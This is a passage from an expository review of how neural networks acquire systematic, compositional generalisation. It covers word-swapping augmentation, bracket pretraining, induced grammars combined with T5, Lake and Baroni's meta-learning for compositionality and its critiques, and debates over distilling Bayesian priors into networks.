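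As Moisio and colleagues observe, such methods can add the withheld combinations to the training data, so the network no longer has to generalise to them. The assumption that similar words are interchangeable is built into the program that swaps them, and it is often wrong in English. "Dates" and "figs" can both follow "a bowl of", but a program that swapped them everywhere would also turn "we set two dates for the meeting" into "we set two figs for the meeting". GECA also can't identify "a cat on a mat" as the same kind of phrase as "a cat", because its fragments are too short.

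In *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025) used templates that mix fixed words with open slots. They drew on construction grammar, a family of theories in which speakers store patterns that vary in flexibility. "Kick the bucket" is almost completely fixed, while "the bigger the better" belongs to a pattern with two slots.

Their program extracts candidate templates from the training commands and favours those whose output length hardly changes when a different word fills a slot. "Look ___ left" ranks low because "look around left" needs eight actions and "look opposite left" only three. The program then replaces the words in the slots with placeholders, and the transformer learns from the result. The transformer scored 47.8% on the "jump" test and about 20% on a test that withheld "around right". With 39% of the training data, it still scored 40.7% on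 "jump".

One of the program's errors involved an exception. "Walk around right" means to turn and walk four times, but "turn around right" means only to turn four times. If the program replaces "turn" with a placeholder, the network can't distinguish the two. A better program would give "turn" its own template and use a placeholder for the other verbs. Templates can represent both a rule and its exceptions, although this program did not always find the right templates.

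### Practising on brackets first

A network can also acquire biases from artificial data before it sees any natural language. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, pretrained transformers the size of GPT-2 on a billion symbols from one of several artificial languages, then trained them on Wikipedia in English, Japanese or Basque.

| Artificial language | Structure | Rank afterwards |
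|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets | Pairs can overlap, as in ( [ ) ] | 1 |
| Nested brackets | Each pair lies wholly inside or outside any other, as in ( [ ] ) | 2 |
| Repetition | Ten random symbols, then the same ten again | 3 |
| Random symbols | None | 4 |

The ranking, based on perplexity, was the same in all three natural languages. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. Making 1% of the opening brackets in the nested language follow the crossing pattern lowered perplexity by 5 points on average, and making 10% do so lowered it by 9.

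Both structures occur in natural language. Clauses nest inside other clauses, while in Swiss German the links between verbs and their objects can cross. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky matched the distances between partners in the two bracket languages, so a difference in distance can't explain the result.

Training on brackets probably taught the networks to look for links between distant symbols. It can't have taught them that words keep their meanings, because brackets have none. The language with fewer restrictions on where a symbol's partner could be was more useful, which counts against the idea that a stricter bias always makes language easier to learn. But perplexity averages over every word of a text, so it doesn't show whether the networks became better at using ordinary words consistently, at recognising idioms, or at something else.

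### Joining a grammar to a network

Shaw and colleagues combined a flexible system with a strict one, a grammar that a program derives from the training examples. Each rule pairs a piece of input with a piece of output, and both can contain slots. In SCAN, for instance, one rule turns "A after B" into the actions for B followed by those for A.

The program starts with a separate rule for each training example, which amounts to memorising everything. It then looks for more general rules that can replace several specific ones, so as to reduce the total description length:

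L = l_N C_N + l_T C_T − Σ log₂(correct derivations / all derivations)

C_N is the number of slots in the rules and C_T is the number of fixed symbols. l_N and l_T are the numbers of bits needed to encode each slot and each fixed symbol. The last term adds bits when the rules allow an input to have several outputs. For example, if a sentence has two possible derivations and one is right, that sentence adds one bit.

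This is much like O'Donnell's trade-off between storing words whole and building them from parts. The grammar could store an idiom whole, and it could have two rules for "dates". When several derivations are possible, a neural network that processes the whole input selects one.

If the grammar can't produce output, T5 answers instead. The table includes results for GeoQuery and for Spider, a set of human-written questions about many databases.

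| Test | Grammar gives an answer | Grammar's answers that are right | T5 alone | Grammar, then T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 100% | 100% | 14.4% | 100% |
| GeoQuery, ordinary test | 80.2% | 95.7% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.3% | 86.4% | 39.1% | 52.2% |
| GeoQuery, new combinations | 43.7% | 94.1% | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| Spider, ordinary test | 1.5% | 87.5% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
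| Spider, new combinations | 0.6% | 85.7% | 60.9% | 60.8% |

The grammar was usually right when it gave an answer, but it answered less often as the questions became less like SCAN's. By itself, it would have scored 76.8% on the ordinary GeoQuery test and 1.3% on Spider's. Its rules require exact matches, so it can't handle an unfamiliar phrase, even a close paraphrase of one in the rules. Spider's query language also has a complicated syntax, in which one part of a question can affect several separate parts of the query.

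Among the GeoQuery questions that the grammar could handle, its strict bias helped more with longer queries than with new combinations. On longer queries, T5 would have got about 56% of these questions right, compared with the grammar's 86%. On new combinations, the figures were about 89% and 94%, so the grammar mostly answered questions that T5 could already answer. On the questions the grammar couldn't handle, T5 was right only about a quarter of the time in both tests. Combining the two systems therefore avoided the grammar's worst failures but left many questions that neither could answer.

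The system uses T5 only if the grammar produces nothing, which could also cause trouble with idioms. If the grammar's training data contained an idiom's words but not the idiom itself, the grammar could produce a literal answer, and the system would not use T5 even if T5 could interpret the idiom correctly. A better rule would compare how confident the grammar and T5 were.

### A different degree for each word

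Several of these methods allow an intermediate degree of systematicity. Russin and colleagues could loosen the separation between their two kinds of vector, and a penalty for inconsistency can be weak or strong. But using one setting for every word has the same drawback as the number c in the kernel learner. A setting strict enough to keep "all" constant may be too strict for "date".

The penalty could instead have a separate strength, λ_w, for each word. Training can't choose these strengths just by minimising the penalty, because it would set them all to zero. Statisticians avoid this kind of problem by adding a term that favours larger values. For example, let D_w² be the average squared difference between a word's vectors in two contexts, and let the penalty for that word be

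λ_w D_w² − ½ ln λ_w

This is lowest when λ_w = 1/(2D_w²). A word with an average squared difference of 0.01 would get a strength of 50, and one with a difference of 4 would get 0.125. The less a word had varied, the harder it would become to change. A new word has no such record, so it would need a strength based on similar words, much like the overhypotheses that Perfors and colleagues modelled for verbs. This is only a sketch, and one risk is that if a network varied "all" for no good reason early in training, the resulting low strength would leave "all" free to keep varying.

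Grammars and templates allow different words to behave differently, because they can store some phrases whole and build others from parts. Shaw and colleagues choose between the two by comparing description lengths, so their grammar doesn't need a list of exceptions. Training data can also contain different evidence for each word, such as "all" with hundreds of nouns and "date" in both of its senses. Swapping words destroys that evidence if the program treats all similar words as interchangeable.

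On present evidence, separating word meaning from word order and swapping words both mainly push a network toward systematicity. Reinforcement learning and pretraining on brackets can improve performance, but neither is designed to produce a particular degree of systematicity. Induced grammars come closest to setting that degree word by word, but their rules fail on much of the language that people actually write. None of these experiments tested idioms or homonyms separately, so the effect of any of these methods on them is unknown.

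## Can a network acquire the human balance by practising on many small languages?

A penalty or an induced grammar builds a preference for stable meanings into the learner. Lake and Baroni tried to teach that preference through practice instead. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains an ordinary transformer on many small artificial languages so that it gets better at learning a new one from a few examples.

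### A hundred thousand languages

Training repeats the following steps.

1. A program makes up a language. It pairs four words with four colours at random and makes three other words functions. A function either follows its one argument or stands between two. The program decides at random whether each argument must be a single colour word or can be a longer phrase, then writes a random pattern for the output. For example, "lug" might turn A and B into B A B A A. If "dax" is red and "wif" is green, "dax lug wif" is then green red green red red.
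2. The program writes 14 study examples and ten queries in this language. No instruction has more than eight words, and no answer has more than eight circles.
3. The network receives one query, followed by all 14 study examples with their answers, as a single long string. It has to produce the answer to the query.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the target answer more likely. In the next language, "dax" may be blue, or it may be a function.

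Because the meanings keep changing, the weights can't usefully store the fact that "dax" is red, so the network has to get each word's meaning from the examples it is given. If the query is "zup fep", attention can bring information to "zup" from the example that shows it as yellow, and to "fep" from an example where "dax fep" is three red circles. The network can then produce three yellow circles. Lake and Baroni froze the weights after training, so the network could learn a new language only through in-context learning.

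They also wanted the network to make mistakes like people's. In training, 80% of queries had the correct answer as their target. For the other 20%, the program generated targets by imitating human errors. Half the time, it translated the query word by word, with one circle for each word. Otherwise, it applied the rules but swapped the arguments of each two-argument function with a probability of 50%.

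The network was tiny by current standards, with about 1.4 million parameters, and it went through its 100,000 practice languages 50 times.

### The network and people

Lake and Baroni tested the network on the language of "fep", "blicket" and "kiki" that they had taught to people. They had left this language out of the practice set, along with versions that swapped its words or colours. They trained ten networks, and the most systematic one got every test instruction right when it gave its most probable answer. The table compares people's answers with answers sampled from that network's probabilities, which allows it to make mistakes.

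| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when these were longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that translated word by word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors on "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The instructions that people found hard also tended to be hard for the network, with a correlation of 0.79 across the ten instructions. Practice was necessary, since the same kind of transformer got none of the test instructions right when it was trained only on the 14 examples.

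The match in overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni made 80% of the targets correct to resemble human accuracy. The network also predicted people's answers no better than the symbolic model with biased lapses (log-likelihoods of −358.1 and −357.2, respectively). The experiment shows that a network can behave much like people on this task, but it gives no reason to prefer the network to a set of explicit rules as an explanation of what people do.

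### Changing what "jump" means

For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words in the existing training data instead of inventing new languages. "Jump" might mean WALK in one exercise and LOOK in the next. The network again had study examples from which to work out the current meanings. In the real test, every word had its usual meaning, and in the "jump" test one example showed "jump" by itself. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

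| Test | Ordinary transformer | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, familiar words in new roles | 6.08% | 0.87% |

MLC got everything wrong on SCAN's longer commands and on the three new structures in COGS. Lake and Baroni attribute this to a lack of productivity, the ability to handle ever longer and more complex expressions. They regard productivity as largely separate from systematicity.

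The method resembles the programs that swap words to make new training data, and it relies on a similar assumption. For COGS, somebody had to supply classes of words that could exchange meanings, such as a list of 406 common nouns. In SCAN, "twice", "and" and "after" kept their meanings throughout training, so the weights could store them, while the network had to find the meanings of "jump" and "walk" in the examples. This is a little like the difference between closed-class and open-class words in English. But the designers decided which words would vary, and no word changed its meaning within an exercise, whereas a word like "date" can change its meaning within a conversation.

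### The same language, other instructions

Lake and Baroni's test used only ten instructions. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the 14 study examples but generated 100 other instructions in the same language. They tested the version of the network that had practised only on correct answers, which Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They tried each instruction with every assignment of words to colours. The network solved 51 instructions under every assignment and 25 under none. For the other 24, its success depended on which word stood for which colour.

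They looked closely at one string, which is "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" in the vocabulary used above. "Dax blicket zup" is red yellow red and "zup fep" is yellow yellow yellow. "Kiki" puts the second group first, so the answer is yellow yellow yellow red yellow red. The network answered correctly in 46% of the 4,320 assignments. In another 24%, it answered as though "blicket" acted last, on everything after it. The words can be grouped that way, although the examples never showed "blicket" acting on a phrase.

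Goodale and Mascarenhas contrast this failure with the network's success on "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the correct answer to that instruction is six yellow circles, and a network that put the groups in the wrong order would still produce it.

The effect of colour is better evidence. The study examples showed the word "zup" only by itself. When it meant green, the network solved the first of these strings 62% of the time, but when it meant yellow, only 16%. Lake suggested by email that the fixed order of the study examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised overall accuracy to 64%, but the figures were still 73% for green and 41% for yellow. Only arbitrary labels differed, as with the nonsense nouns in Goodwin and colleagues' experiment.

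Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed what "fep" did. In the practice languages, every function produced between two and eight items. The network could learn a "fep" that repeated a colour two or three times, but did worse as the number rose toward eight. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or to output it just once. It could not even copy the answers given in study examples that used either rule. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although it had practised shorter and longer rules.

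### Two rules that work apart and fail together

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retrained the transformer to examine what it had learned from practice. They tested it on 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation, and it answered 95.2% of 2,000 new queries correctly. But 178 of these languages had the same combination of three rules as some practice language, with different words and colours. In the practice data, over three-quarters of queries used at most one function. A high score on this test therefore mostly shows that the network can fit new words into familiar patterns.

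More evidence didn't always help the network either. A version that had practised with 15 study examples per language got 88% of new queries right when given 25 examples, but only 41% when given 40. Accuracy probably fell because the larger set made the input much longer than anything in training, but a learner inferring rules should have benefited from the extra examples.

The most revealing test used two rules that were both common during practice. The word "kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it, while the other word, here called "gazzer", joins the two sides in their original order. The study examples showed each word alone and both together, which determined how to group them. Suppose the examples show that "gazzer" acts first, and the query is "dax kiki wif gazzer lug kiki zup", where "dax", "wif", "lug" and "zup" mean red, green, blue and yellow.

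1. "Wif gazzer lug" keeps its order, giving green blue.
2. "Dax kiki" swaps red with that group, giving green blue red.
3. "Kiki zup" swaps the result with yellow, giving yellow green blue red.

The network got none of the 5,000 queries of this form right. In about four-fifths of them it reversed everything, which here gives yellow blue green red and would be correct if "gazzer" meant the same as "kiki". But it was always right on the shorter query "dax kiki wif gazzer lug". It was also right 98.8% of the time on "wif lug dax kiki zup", which supplies the result of the first two steps and leaves only the last swap.

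The opposite arrangement, with one "kiki" between two "gazzers" and "gazzer" acting last, gave similar results. The network answered both parts perfectly but got the whole query right 2.6% of the time. Length alone can't explain this, because the network was always right on queries with three "kikis" and the same number of words. Its accuracy on other mixtures of three functions ranged from 26% to 99%.

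This looks like contextual conditioning, even though no word in the language ever changes its meaning. "Gazzer" kept the order in a short instruction and apparently reversed it in a longer one. But a second network, which had practised without human-like errors, failed the same queries differently. Over half its answers matched the result of applying "gazzer" last, which in the example gives green red yellow blue. It had grouped the words wrongly, and its answers don't suggest that either word had changed its meaning.

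Willkomm and colleagues also tried kinds of rules that never appeared in the practice languages. They compared these with new rules assembled from familiar pieces, using the same number of study examples for each.

| Kind of rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Familiar pieces in a new pairing | 95% |
| One argument, with the function word first | 45% |
| Three arguments | 34% |
| Two arguments, with the function word first | 13% |
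| One argument, left unchanged | 6% |

In another test, the examples implied that "dax" meant blue and yellow together, but never showed "dax" alone. The network always gave a single circle for "dax", even in the 328 languages where it could reproduce every study example. It had apparently learnt from practice that a colour word stands for one circle, and the examples did not override this.

### Would people do better?

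Lake and Baroni had said that the method works only when a new language resembles the practice languages, though the queries may go beyond the study examples. They had also reported that it failed completely on longer commands. They would therefore have predicted the network's trouble with one or nine repetitions and with function words in new positions. This trouble still limits how far the network resembles a human learner, since people can presumably leave a colour unchanged or repeat it nine times without having practised such rules.

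Errors on the queries with alternating rules are harder to excuse, because the two rules, the instruction length and the answer length all fell within the range of the practice data, and the examples determined the right answer. But such queries were rare in the practice data, and more of them might help. Willkomm and colleagues point to an experiment with visual puzzles in which removing two-step combinations from practice cut accuracy on three-step ones from 87% to 21%. They argue that adding the missing combinations would only move the problem to the next combination that hadn't been practised. Nobody has yet shown whether this is true, and they propose using their own queries to find out.

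The biggest gap in both critiques is that nobody has given the new queries to people. Working out from examples whether "gazzer" acts before "kiki" is like working out from a few sums that multiplication comes before addition. Many adults might fail, or might group the words correctly in a short instruction but lose track in a long one. This is quite possible, since people got about a fifth of the original instructions wrong. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network, and argue that its proponents should have checked before declaring success. Their suspicion is most convincing for the effect of colour and the missing rule of length four. It is hard to imagine someone who can repeat a circle three or five times but not four, or who understands an instruction much less often because one word means yellow.

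Human scores would show how closely the network resembles people, but not whether MLC answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of what guarantees systematic behaviour. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the method provides no such guarantee, and the failures they found support that conclusion regardless of how people perform.

### Letting the weights change

MLC's frozen weights also limit the network to words and symbols from its training. Another form of meta-learning lets the weights keep changing as the network learns the new language. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) used this form in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* to try to give a network a Bayesian model's prior, the probability that the model assigns to each hypothesis before any data are observed.

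1. A program makes up formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Languages with short definitions are more likely, so the program favours simple rules.
2. A temporary copy of the network trains on some strings from one of these languages. The copy then takes a test on other strings from it.
3. The errors on this test determine how to adjust the original network's starting weights, so that another copy would learn the language better.
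4. The process repeats with thousands of languages. The final starting weights then undergo ordinary training on a language the network has never met.

If the copy trains for just one step, the adjustment is

θ ← θ − β∇L_test(θ − α∇L_train(θ))

Here θ is the set of starting weights, L_train and L_test are the errors on the two sets of strings, and ∇ gives the direction in which an error rises fastest. The constants α and β set the step sizes. The expression in brackets is the copy's weights after training. Meta-learning therefore favours starting weights that perform well after training, even if they perform poorly before it.

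McCoy and Griffiths tested the resulting network on 56 formal languages. An ordinary network of the same design, an LSTM, needed roughly ten times as many examples as a Bayesian program built for the task. The network with the improved starting weights nearly matched the Bayesian program. It learned each language in at most two and a half minutes, while the Bayesian program took up to seven days.

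The meta-trained network could also learn from 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children, which was too much for the Bayesian program. Its perplexity was slightly lower than the ordinary network's, at 19.67 against 19.75. The advantage was larger for a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, at 51.2 against 57.4. Meta-training also usually improved how well the network handled deeply nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". McCoy and Griffiths present meta-learning as a tool for giving a network a chosen bias, not as an account of how people got theirs.

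*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) makes a stronger claim for the approach. It argues that meta-learned networks can carry out Bayesian inference, so they should be able to explain any behaviour that a Bayesian model explains.

### A taste for simplicity or a way to count?

If the network had absorbed a preference for simple languages, practising on complicated ones should have harmed its learning. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested this with 5,000 formal languages. Some networks practised mostly on the simpler languages and others mostly on the more complicated ones. Both groups learnt new languages much better than networks without practice, with no clear difference between the two groups.

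Then they had networks practise on a single language, with its symbols reassigned at random each time. Some of these languages require counting. In the language AB, AABB, AAABBB, for instance, a learner must track how many As it has seen. One such language could help as much as all 5,000, whereas languages that need no memory of this kind gave little consistent benefit. Practice also did not help GRUs, a related design that can't count the way LSTMs can.

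Goodale and colleagues conclude that practice gives a network mechanisms it can reuse, such as counters. They didn't look for counters inside their networks, so the evidence is indirect. But practising on one language seems unlikely to teach a preference for simple languages in general.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* that the method supplies no prior in the usual sense. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning. McCoy and Griffiths' network starts with better weights, but from then on its training only fits it to the data.

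Suppose a learner has to estimate one number, and the number that best fits its examples is 10. Its estimate starts at 0, and each training step moves it a tenth of the remaining distance. The estimate is 4.1 after five steps, 7.9 after 15 and 9.9 after 50, so the starting point acts like a prior only if training stops early. A Bayesian learner that gave its prior and its examples equal weight would settle at 5, however long it went on calculating.

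McCoy and Griffiths stopped training early, after six passes through the data when the network had ten examples and 15 when it had a hundred. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the network's errors on new strings rose, most clearly in languages where few of the test strings had occurred in training. Well and colleagues argue against the idea that early stopping is part of the method and supplies the missing prior. They say that the mathematical result behind this idea covers much simpler learners, and that nothing in the method determines when to stop.

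They also question the original score, which considered only the 25 most probable strings in a language. For the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, they checked whether the network ended much longer strings in the right place.

| Training strings | Most As in a training string | Original score (1 is perfect) | Most As with a correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
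| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

The Bayesian program learns the rule from 1,000 strings and so gets every length right. For longer strings, the network predicted the ending earlier and earlier. Well and colleagues count this as a failure to generalise, but it is remarkable that the network could handle 51 As after training on ten strings with no more than four (first row). Ten thousand times as much data didn't extend its range. One would expect this if practice had given the network a slightly inaccurate counter, as Goodale and colleagues' account suggests, and training on the new language did little to improve it.

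Part of this dispute is about the word "prior". Starting weights can supply an inductive bias whether or not they amount to a prior, and McCoy and Griffiths clearly gave their network a useful bias. The evidence is against their description of it as a preference for simplicity. Strings in formal languages have no meanings, so none of these experiments shows whether the same method could make a network expect words to keep their meanings.

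### Which human biases has practice reproduced?

Lake and Baroni also trained networks to imitate the people who guessed at instructions without seeing any examples. Each network learnt from the answers of 23 or 24 people and then predicted the other participants' answers.

| Bias | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| One circle for each word | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Circles in the order of the words | 79.3% | 85.0% |
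| A different answer for each instruction | 93.1% | 99.0% |

The network predicted people's guesses with a log-likelihood of −693.1, far better than the −1,008.5 of a symbolic model with all three biases built in, so it must have learnt further regularities in the guesses. But it learnt the biases from people's answers. A network trained only on correct answers predicted the guesses much less well, at −1,218.3, so practice in following rules was apparently not enough to produce the human biases.

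However, behaviour similar to two of them can arise without human data. When Willkomm and colleagues put a function word first, the network that had never practised on human-like errors usually gave one circle per word, in the order of the words. The practice languages all join phrases in order when no function applies, and the network may have applied that rule here. Lake and Baroni also report that their networks missed finer details of human biases that they hadn't trained the networks to imitate.

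The most relevant bias here is the assumption that a new word will keep its meaning. MLC reproduces this bias well in patterns the network has practised, but unreliably in others. The method hasn't taught a network when to give up the assumption, because every practice language was perfectly regular. The mistakes that Lake and Baroni mixed in were random, so they couldn't teach the network to treat any particular word or phrase as an exception.

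The program that makes up the languages could add exceptions to some of them. In those languages, "blicket" might do one thing after "dax" and another after every other word, while in the rest every word would always do the same thing. The network would then have to judge from the study examples how much consistency to expect, as the adults who learnt when to use "ka" did. This would be a more direct attempt to teach the human balance than any experiment described here.
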